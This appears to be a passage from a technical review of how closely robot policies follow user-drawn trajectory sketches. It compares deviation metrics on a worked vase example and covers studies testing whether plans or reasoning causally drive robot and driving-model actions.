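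It is unknown how closely the arm followed these patterns. RT-Trajectory presents them in pictures and video, among tests that needed "little to moderate trajectory prompt engineering", but doesn't report how many drawings or attempts each success took, or how much the arm rounded the corners. An arm could make every turn in the right order and still cut a corner closely enough to hit a vase.

### Leaving the line at the drawer

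RT-Trajectory's robot can also abandon its sketch. In an example from Gu and colleagues, it had to open a drawer using a sketch generated by a language model's code. The gripper went to the handle but failed to open the drawer. The robot then grasped the drawer's edge and pulled it open. The project page shows two rollouts with such retries.

The sketch was a plan for opening the drawer by its handle, so the robot departed from one of the sketch's endpoints as well as its route. Gu and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that don't use learning, and it is an advantage for opening a drawer. They also credit some of the policy's success at picking things up to its adjusting to how an object lies. Some of RT-Trajectory's successes may therefore have come from departing from the sketch.

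The retry is the clearest of these examples that the line is not a constraint. A controller that had to stay within a tolerance of the line would have stopped or tried the handle again. If the edge of the drawer had been freshly painted, the user would have wanted the robot to stop.

Gu and colleagues list as a limitation that their policy makes only a "best effort" to follow the line and doesn't follow it more strictly near fragile objects. The published version also lists the requirement that the gripper stay visible to the camera throughout, which a detour behind a tall vase could violate.

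RT-Trajectory gives users no way to mark part of the line as strict. Adding a colour for "stay on the line here" would be easy, but teaching the policy what the colour means would be much harder, because training data with hindsight labels would contain no examples in which strict and loose parts of the line required different actions.

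## How is departure from the line measured, and how much is reported?

To measure how far an arm strayed from a drawn line, researchers have to record the gripper's path and calculate a number for the gap between that path and the line. There are several ways to calculate it, and the choice sometimes changes which of two paths is rated closer to the line.

### Two paths past a vase

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, so that positions in the image correspond to centimetres on the table. A cup stands at (0, 0) and a mat lies at (40, 0). Between them, at (20, 0), is a vase with a radius of 5 centimetres. The user draws a line around the far side of the vase through five points:

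(0, 0), (10, 10), (20, 12), (30, 10), (40, 0)

The arm then takes one of two paths, and its sensors record the gripper's position at five points:

Path A: (0, 0), (10, 7), (20, 8), (30, 7), (40, 0)

Path B: (0, 0), (10, 10), (20, 4), (30, 10), (40, 0)

Path A runs closer to the vase than the line does, but clears it by about 3 centimetres. Path B matches the line at every point except the middle one, where it comes within 4 centimetres of the vase's centre and the gripper hits the vase.

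Endpoint error is the distance between an endpoint of the sketch and where the gripper started, stopped, grasped or released. Both paths start at the cup and finish at the mat, so both have zero endpoint error.

The next two measures use the distance from each recorded point to the nearest point of the sketch. These distances are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 centimetres for path A, and 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0 centimetres for path B. Mean deviation is their average, 2.0 centimetres for A and 1.6 for B. Maximum deviation is the largest of them, 4 centimetres for A and 8 for B.

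So the path that breaks the vase has the better average. A large departure barely raises the mean if it is brief, and a brief one is enough to break a vase. (Measuring to the straight segments between the sketch's points, instead of to the points themselves, gives means of 1.63 and 1.57. The ranking stays the same.)

The mean also depends on how long the arm spends in each place, because robots usually record their position at regular intervals. If the gripper waits over the cup for another 15 readings before starting path A, the mean deviation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 centimetres, although the path hasn't changed.

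The maximum doesn't have this problem, but a single faulty sensor reading can inflate it. Like the mean, it ignores direction. If the middle point of path B were at (20, 20) instead of (20, 4), the gripper would swing wide of the vase, but the mean and maximum deviations would still be 1.6 and 8.

All these numbers measure how well the arm followed the drawing, which only partly indicates whether the vase is safe. The drawn line passes about 7 centimetres from the vase. If the gripper extends 4 centimetres to either side of its centre, only about 3 centimetres are left for error, so Path A, which strays by 4 centimetres, would hit the vase too.

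### Taking the points in order

Maximum deviation does not depend on the order in which the arm visits the points of the line. Suppose the gripper follows the line to (30, 10), goes back along it to (10, 10), and then follows it forward again to the mat. Its maximum deviation is zero because it never leaves the line.

The discrete Fréchet distance, which Gu and colleagues used to compare executed paths with training paths, takes the order of points into account. It matches points on the sketch with points on the executed path in sequence. A point on one can match several consecutive points on the other, but the matching can't go backward along either.

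Let c(i, j) be the distance between point i of the sketch and point j of the executed path, and let F(i, j) be the shortest leash with which the walkers can get that far. Then F(1, 1) = c(1, 1), and for later points

F(i, j) = max{ c(i, j), min[ F(i−1, j), F(i, j−1), F(i−1, j−1) ] }

leaving out any term with an index of zero. The three terms in the square brackets are the ways to arrive at the pair (i, j): the walker on the sketch has just moved, the walker on the executed path has just moved, or both have. The formula picks whichever needs the shortest leash, and lengthens the leash if the new pair of points is farther apart than that. The value at the last pair of points is the Fréchet distance.

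On path B, the first two points coincide with the sketch, so F(2, 2) = 0. The middle points are 8 centimetres apart, so F(3, 3) = 8. The remaining points coincide again, but the leash must still be 8 centimetres long to pass the middle. Waiting doesn't allow a shorter leash, because (20, 4) is even farther from the sketch's other points. The same steps give 4 for path A.

Here the Fréchet distance equals the maximum deviation. For the gripper that doubled back along the line, the Fréchet distance is about 10 centimetres instead of zero, because the gripper's path must be matched to the sketch without going backward along the sketch.

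Robotics papers often use a related measure called dynamic time warping. It also matches the points in order, but it adds up the distances instead of keeping the largest:

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ]

*Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) divides the final sum by the total number of points in the two paths. That gives 1.0 centimetre for path A and 0.8 for path B. Since this is a kind of average, it has the same blind spot as the mean deviation. (The paper uses it to compare different policies' paths with each other, and notes that the result is "not a tracking error".)

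| Measure | Path A, clears the vase | Path B, hits the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint error | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Mean deviation | 2.0 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Dynamic time warping, per point | 1.0 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Maximum deviation | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Discrete Fréchet distance | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Stays within 5 cm of the line | Yes | No |

The last row is a tolerance band. A path passes if its maximum deviation is within a stated limit, and researchers can report the share of trials that passed. This is probably the most useful form for a user, since it is close to the definition of a constraint.

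But the band has to be narrow compared with the detour. With a band of 25 centimetres to either side of the drawn line, both paths would pass. So would a path straight through the vase, because the drawn line is never more than 12 centimetres from the direct route. A mirror image of the line, around the wrong side of the vase, would also pass.

A pass rate is also imprecise when it comes from few trials. If an arm stays within the band in all 20 trials, its true rate of leaving the band could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

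### How often AnyUser's robot kept to the line

*AnyUser* separately reports how often a robot kept to the drawn lines and how often it finished its task. The main test used a wheeled base instead of an arm in simulated homes, so the lines were mostly routes across a room. Trained raters judged the results.

A task counted as complete if the robot achieved its main aim without anyone stepping in, even if it departed slightly from the line. The robot counted as strictly adherent if it completed the task and stayed within a tolerance band. The paper's examples of these bands are 25 centimetres to either side for mopping a floor and 5 centimetres for wiping a table.

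The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. Dividing one by the other gives the third.

| Sketch | Completed | Completed and kept to the line | Share of completed tasks that kept to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 2 corners) | 74.6% | 62.5% | 84% |
| Medium (3 to 5 corners) | 60.2% | 47.9% | 80% |
| Long (6 or more corners) | 46.7% | 33.5% | 72% |

More than a quarter of the completed long tasks therefore involved leaving the line by more than the tolerance.

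Cluttered surroundings made little difference to adherence. On long tasks, the completion rate ranged from 42% on staircases to 52% in living rooms, but in every type of scene, 71% to 73% of completed tasks kept to the line.

The raters also scored each segment of the line separately. Of the segments the robot completed successfully, about 77% closely matched the drawing. A sketch with six corners has at least seven segments. If each had an independent 77% chance of matching, all seven would match only about 16% of the time, far below the 72% in the table. So either the bad segments were concentrated in a few tasks, or the raters accepted deviations over a whole route that they marked down in a single segment. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, since a turn that is a few degrees off can be scored as a failed turn and still leave the robot well within 25 centimetres of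 the line.

In another comparison, the researchers withheld the sketch from the network, leaving only the photograph and the text. Across sketches of all lengths, completion fell from 60.9% to 32.1%, and completion with strict adherence fell from 48.4% to 20.2%. Even without the sketch, the robot kept to the line in 63% of the tasks it completed, compared with 79% when the network had the sketch.

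One possible reason for this is that the tasks the robot could do without a drawing probably had an obvious route, which the user would also have drawn. Some information about the drawing may also have reached the network through the text, because AnyUser's default prompt has fields for each segment's length and change of direction. In either case, a robot can score well on adherence without looking at the line, so researchers need to alter the line to show that it guided the robot.

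### Departures built into AnyUser

Some of AnyUser's departures follow from its design. The software starts a new segment wherever the line turns by more than 30 degrees, or after half a metre. For each segment, the network picks one of seven commands: four turns (45 or 90 degrees to the left or right), going forward, checking whether there is room under an obstacle, and covering an area in a zigzag.

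Users will rarely draw a corner of exactly 45 or 90 degrees. The default prompt instructs the network to choose the 45-degree turn for any change of direction between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, so the robot's heading can be off by as much as 22.5 degrees. At that error, driving half a metre puts the robot about 19 centimetres from the drawn line, which is within the band for mopping but far outside the band for wiping.

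On the long tasks, adding 22.5-degree turn commands and using smaller forward steps raised the share of completed tasks that kept to the line from 72% to 78%. Allowing only 90-degree turns and using larger steps lowered it to 66%. The finer commands also slightly reduced the completion rate, from 46.7% to 45.6%, which the paper attributes to longer sequences giving errors more chances to build up.

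The obstacle rule also makes the robot depart from the line. When the robot detects something within 30 centimetres ahead and can't pass underneath, it stops, abandons the rest of the segment and goes on to the next one. If a user draws a line that heads towards a floor vase and turns aside 20 centimetres before it, the robot stops 30 centimetres away, skips the last 10 centimetres of the segment and turns early. This probably protects the vase, but the robot can't follow the line as drawn, even if the network reads it perfectly.

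The researchers audited a sample of failures on long tasks to find the main causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misreading the photograph or the live camera view | 29.1% |
| Matching the sketch to the wrong part of the scene | 23.7% |
| Choosing the wrong command | 20.8% |
| Drifting while carrying out a command | 19.6% |
| Stopping or timing out because of safety checks | 6.8% |

The first two causes account for more than half of the failures. Both concern locating the line in the room, so even perfect motors would not have prevented these failures. About 58% of the failures occurred in the last third of the route, which fits the paper's explanation that small errors accumulate.

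AnyUser also reports results from real robots. Thirty-two people drew instructions for a mobile robot that mopped a floor and an arm that wiped a table, and an expert rated how well each robot's movements matched the drawing on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 across the four groups of participants, and completion ranged from 86% to 96%. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure how far the robots strayed from the line. Completion may have been so much higher than in the simulated homes because participants specified only two kinds of task, after a tutorial.

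The exact percentages from the simulation deserve some caution. The error bars in the paper's charts show "simulated standard error", which is the variability the researchers expected, not how much the results actually varied. The overall completion rates are also hard to reconcile. One comparison gives about 60% and another gives 74.2%, although the two have nearly identical rates for short, medium and long sketches. The higher figure would be possible only if at least 95% of the sketches were short. The gap between completing a task and keeping to the line appears in all of the paper's comparisons, so it is probably more reliable than any single number.

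AnyUser's training penalty for straying from the sketch already uses dynamic time warping. For the evaluation, the researchers preferred human raters because, they argue, automated scoring can miss nuances of what a user meant. That is a fair reason to use raters, but the researchers could have reported the distances as well.

### Blaming failures on the path

Li and colleagues took a different approach with HAMSTER's planner and executor. They looked at failed tasks and asked which part of the system was responsible. They distinguish three types of failure:

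- The planner produces a wrong path, for example because it misunderstands the instruction or because something in the scene moves after it has drawn the path.
- The executor doesn't follow the path. It might misjudge whether a point on the flat image is above an object or behind it, or go to the wrong object.
- The executor follows the path but bungles the action, for instance by gripping an object at an angle that lets it slip.

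Not following the path accounted for 72% of failures with RVT-2 as the executor and 10% with 3D Diffuser Actor. Bungled actions accounted for the remaining 28% and 90%, so the figures seem to leave out cases in which the planner's path was wrong.

Both executors learned from the same recordings. Their average scores for picking up objects and putting them in bowls were almost the same, at 0.79 for RVT-2 and 0.78 for 3D Diffuser Actor, though RVT-2 did worse at pressing buttons and knocking things over. The two executors failed for very different reasons, which the pick-and-place scores don't show.

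Li and colleagues suspect that RVT-2 has trouble detecting the path because it rebuilds the scene from virtual viewpoints before acting, which can break up a line drawn on the original image. 3D Diffuser Actor processes the original image directly. In a small test that supports their explanation, they gave RVT-2 the path as a separate image instead of drawing it over the scene. It fully completed ten out of ten tasks, up from seven. With the camera in a new position, it completed nine, up from four.

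Li and colleagues counted a departure only if the task failed, so the 10% for 3D Diffuser Actor is a share of its failures and doesn't mean that it followed the path 90% of the time. If an executor failed in 30 of 100 trials, and three of those failures came from leaving the path, the figure would be 10% whether the arm traced the path in all 70 successful trials or cut every corner. They also don't state how far the executor must stray to count as having left the path.

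Elsewhere in the paper, they compared planners by asking five robotics researchers to rank the paths by how likely each was to succeed. They chose rankings over a distance measure such as mean squared error because many different paths can accomplish the same task. This makes sense for a planner, since there is no single correct path to compare with. But the executor receives one particular path, so its distance from that path is well defined.

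### A robot hand that loses its plan

*Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) also reports losing the path as the most common problem. In its system, a vision-language model looks at a scene and plans three-dimensional paths for a robot hand and for certain points on the objects, such as the head of a hammer or the handle of a drawer. No person draws these paths. A second policy then controls the hand.

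Unlike the executors in RT-Trajectory and HAMSTER, this second policy trains in simulation, and part of its reward depends on following the plan. The reward shrinks as the points on the objects get farther, on average, from their planned positions. The hand follows the planned wrist path by default, and the policy can make only limited corrections.

If the points stray too far from the plan during training, the attempt ends early. The starting limit ranges from 3 centimetres for closing scissors to 20 centimetres for opening a fridge, and it halves by the end of training. This resembles the rule that defines a constraint, but it applies to the average over the points and is used only to speed up learning.

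The policy failed to track the whole plan in 26% of the test rollouts. The vision-language model misplaced points in 5%, and in 3% the hand followed the whole plan but the task still failed. The tests covered eight simulated tasks, with 2,000 attempts per evaluation.

Not all of the 26% should be attributed to the policy. De Bakker and colleagues say it is unclear how many of these cases come from the policy's limitations and how many from unrealistic plans. In the fridge task, for example, the planner often mixed up the directions of the axes, which produced nonsensical plans that no policy could have carried out.

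They also found that some rollouts succeeded although the hand tracked only part of the plan. HAMSTER's analysis of failures would have missed these. Skipping part of the plan may not matter when opening a fridge, but a rollout that skipped part of a drawn detour could have succeeded and still broken something on the way.

### Distances in other recent papers

Few papers seem to report the distance between a user's drawing and the path a learned policy then executed. The 2025 and 2026 papers that report distances for executed paths mostly measure them against a reference other than a user's drawing.

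*CosmoH2G* (2026), which is about transferring human hand movements to a gripper, compares the executed path with a reference path in three dimensions. It uses dynamic time warping, divides the result by the length of the sequence, and converts it into a score:

S = 1 − min(D/τ, 1)

D is the distance per point, and τ is 20% of the table's width. A perfect match scores 1, and a distance of τ or more scores 0.

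On a table one metre wide, τ is 20 centimetres. If we divide by the five points of the vase example, path A scores 0.90 and path B, which hits the vase, scores 0.92. An arm that went straight from the cup to the mat, through the middle of the vase, would still score 0.68. The score may be reasonable for judging the general shape of a movement, but it would be a poor check of whether a robot followed a detour.

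*Dream.exe* (2026) extracts paths from videos made by generative models, has a simulated robot execute them, and measures how far the gripper strayed from the path it was told to follow. This is closer to what a user who doesn't want the robot to hit a vase would want to know. One of the paper's measures is the 95th percentile of the position error, in centimetres, which is the distance the gripper stayed within for 95% of the readings.

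The 95th percentile is much less sensitive than the mean to long stretches of accurate tracking, and one bad sensor reading barely affects it. But it leaves out the worst 5% of the motion. In a ten-second movement, that is half a second, long enough to knock over a vase. Reporting the maximum as well would show how large those deviations get.

Work that starts from actual drawings tends to be vaguer about distance. *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025) converts hand-drawn sketches into three-dimensional paths that help a robot learn a task. It cites an executed path as evidence that the method is practical and copes with imperfect sketches, but this judgement about usefulness does not specify how many centimetres separated the path from the drawing.

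Yang and colleagues published an average distance for traces that their robot made itself. AnyUser used lines that came from people or a program imitating them and that stayed fixed, but it reports results as pass rates and ratings. A user can't learn from either paper whether a gripper will stay within 3 centimetres of a line around a vase.

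## Does the path cause the motion, or does the robot act on the scene?

A gripper that stays within a centimetre of a drawn line may not be using the line. Suppose a kettle stood on the near side of a vase while the demonstrations were recorded, so every demonstrator carried the cup around the far side. A policy trained on those recordings will probably take the far side whatever the user draws. If the user draws a line around the far side, the robot's path will match it closely enough to score well on every measure of distance. The problem appears only when somebody removes the kettle and draws a line around the near side.

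A test of whether the line matters has to change the line and keep everything else the same, including the objects, the arm's starting position and any random numbers the policy uses. If the motion then changes, the line must have caused the change.

### Faithfulness to a plan

Much of the work on this problem concerns models that write out their reasoning before they act. A driving model might write that it will slow down for a pedestrian, and then slow down. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrived at its action.

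Faithfulness itself has a weak and a strong version. Behavioural faithfulness is consistency between the text and the action, which one can check by comparing them. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the action to result from the text, and checking that means overwriting the text to see what changes. Let o be the observation, z the written plan and a the action, and write do(z = z′) for replacing the plan with another one, z′. For a plan with a single step, the definition comes down to

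p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

In a mechanistically faithful policy, the observation has no further influence on the action once the plan is fixed. Foutter and colleagues show that such a policy always produces text consistent with its action, if the judge of consistency makes no mistakes. Consistent text doesn't prove that a policy is faithful, because a model can write a plan that matches its action and still compute the action in some other way.

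Requiring the drawn path alone to determine the motion is too strict, because the arm then couldn't adjust to a cup standing 2 centimetres from where the line ends. A user who wants to protect a vase needs only the weaker guarantee that changing the line changes the route accordingly.

Experiments on driving models show that a model's reasoning can be consistent with the car's path while doing little to cause it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four models while leaving the camera images unchanged. To correct for the effect of wording alone, they also gave each model a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted the change it caused in the car's path. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

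In 187 of 202 scenes, one of the models, AutoVLA, steered to the side that its text named. But rewriting the decision in the text moved its path only about 8% as far as blanking the cameras did, and pasting in a decision from a different scene moved it about 0.5% as far. Deleting the text moved it more, about 19% as far. AutoVLA apparently needed some text, but the text's meaning had little effect on the path.

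Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its path ended on the side named in the text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what guessing would achieve. But rewriting the decision moved the path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, the largest effect of changed meaning in any of the four models. Someone who checked only whether the text matched the motion would have picked AutoVLA as the model that acts on its reasoning.

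### Erasing the waypoints

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* applies this kind of test to a robot arm. The paper adapts π0.5, an existing VLA, into a planner and an executor. The planner produces up to seven waypoints at a time, each with a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and the number of time steps for getting there. The executor turns the waypoints into movements one by one. It also has access to the camera images and the written instruction.

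The executor works by flow matching, which means that it starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a short series of movements. Two runs in the same situation therefore differ a little. The researchers used this variation as the unit for their first measure, sensitivity:

S = (change in the movements when only the waypoint changes) / (change in the movements when only the noise changes)

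Both quantities are medians over the same 64 segments of motion. The noise stays fixed for the top quantity, so any difference must come from the waypoint. A sensitivity of 100% means changing the waypoint affects the robot's movements about as much as sampling new noise does.

Their second measure, utility, is the success rate with the plan intact minus the success rate with its targets erased. They erase a target by replacing it with the arm's current position, so the plan becomes an instruction to stay in place, but they keep the gripper commands and durations.

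In the standard design, the executor receives each waypoint as a few extra items in its input. Its sensitivity to erased targets was 0.6%. In 500 simulated trials on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, the arm succeeded 91.0% of the time with the plan intact. Erasing every target didn't lower that rate, so the targets' utility was zero.

The executor did respond to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the movements by 281% of the noise level, and swapping the written instruction changed them by 158%. Adding four time steps to a waypoint's duration changed them by 19%. The executor seems to have taken some of its timing from the plan, but its destinations from the images and the instruction.

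These waypoints are much closer together than the endpoints of a sketch. In the LIBERO-Long recordings, half of the segments between waypoints lasted seven time steps or fewer, about a third of a second. Erasing the targets therefore removed the planned route as well as the destination, but the arm could still complete tasks without them.

Comparing the plan with the motion would probably not have shown this. The planner and executor learned from the same demonstrations, so the planned positions and the arm's movements would tend to agree even if the executor never used the positions.

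Erasing part of a robot's plan is also a different test from building a robot without one. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) describes a robot policy that produces a trace of text and images to guide its actions. A version that neither produced nor received traces succeeded in 37.7% of LIBERO-Long trials, compared with 92.4% for the full system. The trace was useful, or functional in Foutter and colleagues' terms. But the comparison is between two different networks, so it doesn't show how the full system would move if somebody edited its trace, which is what a user who draws a line needs to know.

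### Making the executor use its plan

One way to give the target more influence over the executor is naive goal injection, which feeds the displacement from the arm's current position to the target into every layer of the executor. This raised sensitivity from 0.6% to 348%, but the success rate fell to 15%.

The trouble comes from the training demonstrations, in which the displacement to the next waypoint is almost exactly the sum of the movements the executor has to predict. If the target is 14 centimetres to the right and the duration is seven steps, moving 2 centimetres right at each step will be close to what the demonstrator did. The executor can therefore reach a low loss by dividing the displacement by the number of steps, while hardly using the camera. The researchers call this the displacement-integrator shortcut.

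Naive injection fails when the robot has to work from the planner's targets, which are sometimes slightly wrong. If a target is 2 centimetres from the handle of a cup, the executor has to see the handle to correct the error. With naive injection, the executor's response to a swapped camera image was only 27% of its response in the standard design, and all the failures were timeouts.

(The naive version used a planner that writes its waypoints one number at a time, while the other two versions write a whole waypoint at once. This difference probably doesn't explain the collapse, since the slower planner reached 92.2% with the standard executor.)

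Of the three versions, the one with naive injection is by far the worst at its tasks, but it comes closest to the strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness because its motion depends heavily on the plan and only weakly on the camera images.

The second repair, normalized goal modulation, still feeds the displacement into every layer, but first scales it by the typical size of displacements in the demonstrations. It then limits the executor's reliance on the target in three ways.

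**Gating.** The early stages of refinement set the rough direction of the movements, and the late stages settle the details. Let t run from 1, when there is only noise, to 0, when the movements are finished. The added signal is multiplied by

g(t) = (t − 0.2)/0.3, limited to values between 0 and 1

The plan's influence stays at full strength until t falls to 0.5, then fades to zero at t = 0.2. The plan can steer the arm in roughly the right direction, while the last corrections depend mainly on the images.

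During training, the researchers added random errors to the targets, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in units where a typical displacement is about 1, and left the demonstrated movements unchanged. Simple arithmetic on the displacement then gives wrong answers, so the executor does better if it checks the target against the images. For targets this noisy, the formula w = σ²/(σ² + s²) suggests that an executor with no other information should go about two-thirds of the way to the target. HAMSTER's executor also trained on perturbed paths.

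**Dropout.** In 15% of training cases, a placeholder replaced the target altogether. This keeps the executor able to act without one.

During training, the noise and dropout also applied to the waypoint in the executor's ordinary input, because otherwise the executor could have read a clean copy of the target there. The noise and dropout are off when the trained robot runs, but the gate stays on.

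| | Standard design | Naive injection | Normalized goal modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to erased targets | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| Sensitivity to a longer duration | 19% | 106% | 26.4% |
| Response to a swapped image, compared with the standard design | 100% | 27% | 82% |
| Success with the plan intact | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| Success lost when targets are erased | 0 points | 14 points | 7.4 points |

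With normalized goal modulation, the executor used the targets and kept most of its response to the camera. It also succeeded more often than the standard version. Still, 42.6% is a moderate figure, because it means that erasing a target changed the movements less than fresh noise did. Swapping the camera image changed them about six times as much as erasing the target. (That comparison is a little unfair to the plan, since a different image is a much bigger change than a target a third of a second away.)

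When every waypoint specified no movement, the robot's success rate fell by 7.4 percentage points, from 96.2% to 88.8%. The images and the instruction were enough for most of these tasks, so even an executor that uses its plan would lose little without it.

This makes utility a poor measure for a drawn detour. If the cup can reach the mat by either side of the vase, erasing the detour from the sketch does not lower the success rate, even for a policy that would have traced it perfectly. Utility would fall only if the task required going around the far side.

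Sensitivity is limited in a different way because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. An executor that moved left whenever its target moved right would have high sensitivity. For a drawn path, the useful number is closer to w in the earlier toy example, which measures how far and to which side the executed path shifts when the user shifts the line.

### From waypoints to drawn lines

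These results apply only partly to trajectory sketches. The waypoints came from a network trained on the same demonstrations as the executor, so they probably resembled the executor's training data, whereas a person can draw a line unlike anything in those demonstrations. The waypoints are also positions in the robot's coordinates, while a sketch is a mark on an image that the policy must first interpret.

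The results come from a single family of models, with each version trained only once. The gap between 91.0% and 96.2% is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 trials, but another training run might have given different rates. The erasure tests took place only in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, success went from 46 to 51 of 60 trials with normalized goal modulation, a difference that could easily be chance.

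The most important difference from RT-Trajectory is that the waypoint executor receives a written instruction. The instruction identifies the object to pick up and where to put it, so the executor can use it instead of the plan. RT-Trajectory's only instruction is the sketch, so it can't ignore the sketch entirely. But it could take only the endpoints from the sketch and rely on its training and the camera image for the motion between them. It could then ignore the middle of the line, much as the waypoint executor could ignore the plan.

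Some experiments change the drawing but keep the scene the same. *MolmoAct* (2025) presents a VLA that predicts a path on the image before it acts. The researchers gave it ambiguous instructions such as "pick up the bowl", and once it had predicted a path to one bowl, they sketched a path to the other. Steering by sketch succeeded in 75% of cases, 33 percentage points more than steering by open-ended instructions from ten participants. This is good evidence that a drawn line can control where an arm goes. It doesn't show whether the arm follows the line's route, because testing that would require different lines to the same bowl.

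*SketchPlan* (2025) comes closer to testing what affects the route, though for drones. Its model turns a flat sketch and a depth image, which records how far away things are, into a three-dimensional flight path. More curved sketches produced more curved paths when the depth image stayed the same. When the scene changed but the sketch didn't, the path's curvature changed with the positions of the obstacles. So the sketch and the scene both influence the route. However, the evidence is a few plotted examples, and in one of them the planned path didn't follow a turn of almost 90 degrees in the sketch.

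### The pull of familiar movements

An executor that doesn't follow its plan often repeats a movement from its training. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on 381 altered versions of tasks it had learned. Some had objects in new places, and others had an instruction that named a different object, destination or action. An annotator watched each attempt and compared it with the movements in the training data.

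| What the arm did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Carried out the original task | 200 |
| Carried out a different task from training | 59 |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 |
| Carried out the altered task, at least approximately | 101 |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 |

The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the attempts. The share rose to 87% of 291 attempts after excluding two kinds of alteration so mild that the original movement could still be correct. A second annotator labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed with the first about 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar. Another VLA, GR00T N1.7, followed familiar behaviours in 73% of the same 381 tasks.

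Chen and colleagues call these attempts "retrieval-like" because they resemble a demonstration; the term doesn't refer to a mechanism inside the network. When they moved the target object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 attempts, so it wasn't simply replaying recorded positions. In nine further attempts, they put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object by 10 centimetres. The arm tracked the shift accurately and picked up the wrong object all nine times.

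So a policy can use its camera well while carrying out the wrong movement. A sketch-following policy that behaved like this might take the usual direct route from the cup to the mat, adjusting to the exact position of each. Its grasp and release would match the drawing, but it would leave out the detour around the vase.

This experiment used no drawn lines. A sketch describes each stretch of a motion, which a sentence doesn't, so a policy like RT-Trajectory may be less likely to fall back on familiar movements. One of its trials suggests this. The sketch led all the way down to a bottle, while the most similar training paths all came from closing a drawer and stayed too high. A plot by Gu and colleagues shows that the arm went down and reached the bottle. But the bottle was visible to the camera and the grasp came at the end of the path, so this trial also doesn't test whether the arm follows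 the middle of the line.

Different training data can make retrieval-like attempts less common. Chen and colleagues added recordings in which the same instruction called for different movements in different scenes, and trained on them in matched pairs. The share of retrieval-like attempts fell from 69% to 47%, although they also changed which parts of the network they trained. A cleaner comparison on a real arm used 400 recordings in each case. When all 400 came from one arrangement of objects, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. With recordings from four arrangements and the paired training, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

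### Information that doesn't control the arm

A policy can encode an input without acting on it, so finding a representation of the drawn line inside the network would not by itself show that the line determines the motion. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left the objects in place and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, the four policies they tested still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, even though simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy.

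Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, intervened inside π0.5 to find out what determined its movements. The instruction can affect them by two routes: through the image, by marking where the named object is, or directly. They moved the target object and ran 200 trials with each route blocked in turn.

| Connection blocked | Trials in which the arm reached the moved object |
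|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The connection through the image pulled the arm towards the object's actual position, and the direct connection pulled it back to where the object had been during training. Both were active at once, and the direct connection usually had the stronger effect. So whether a policy "uses" an input may have no simple answer. A drawn line could likewise influence the arm, even if the arm still follows a habit where the two diverge.

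In the original scenes, with every object in its usual place, blocking the direct connection made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both connections led to the same spot, so these trials didn't reveal the conflict between them. Similarly, a robot may follow a hundred drawn lines along its usual routes and still take the direct route the first time a line detours around the vase.

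## How much of the route does a flat drawing leave open?

A policy can trace a drawn line exactly in the camera image and still take a route the user didn't intend. The image is flat, so many different gripper movements look identical in it.

### One pixel, many positions

In the pinhole model, a point's place in the image depends only on the ratios X/Z and Y/Z. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a gripper at (0.10, 0.20, 1.0) metres appears 60 pixels from the image's centre horizontally and 120 pixels vertically. A gripper at (0.15, 0.30, 1.5) metres appears at the same pixel, although the two positions are about 51 centimetres apart. Every other point on the line from the camera through both positions also appears at that pixel.

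Each pixel in a drawing specifies only a ray from the camera, so a drawn curve specifies a sheet of rays. Any path that stays in this sheet and crosses the rays in order matches the drawing exactly.

Suppose the camera is 80 centimetres above the table. A vase 30 centimetres tall and 10 centimetres wide stands 100 centimetres away, measured along the table. The user wants the cup to go behind the vase and draws a line that crosses the image of the vase halfway up. The ray from the camera through that crossing falls 65 centimetres for every 100 it travels along the table. If the gripper is 5 centimetres above the table when it crosses this ray, it passes about 10 centimetres behind the vase. At a height of 15 centimetres it hits the vase, and at 25 centimetres it passes about 10 centimetres in front.

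A line just above the vase's rim is also ambiguous. It could describe a gripper passing directly over the vase, or one passing 40 centimetres behind it and 10 centimetres above the table.

Measuring adherence in pixels wouldn't reveal the difference, because the distance from the line is zero in every case. Measuring in centimetres requires a three-dimensional reference path, which a flat sketch doesn't provide.

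A camera looking straight down helps because its picture shows which side of the vase the gripper passes. The drawing still leaves the height open, which slightly affects the clearance. If the camera is 1 metre above the table and directly over the vase, the same drawn line puts the gripper 20 centimetres from the vase's centre at table level but 14 centimetres from it at a height of 30 centimetres.

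### Adding height to the sketch

A policy that receives a flat line has to infer depth from the camera image and from patterns it learned in training. The image helps more at a grasp than between endpoints, where the gripper is usually in empty air.

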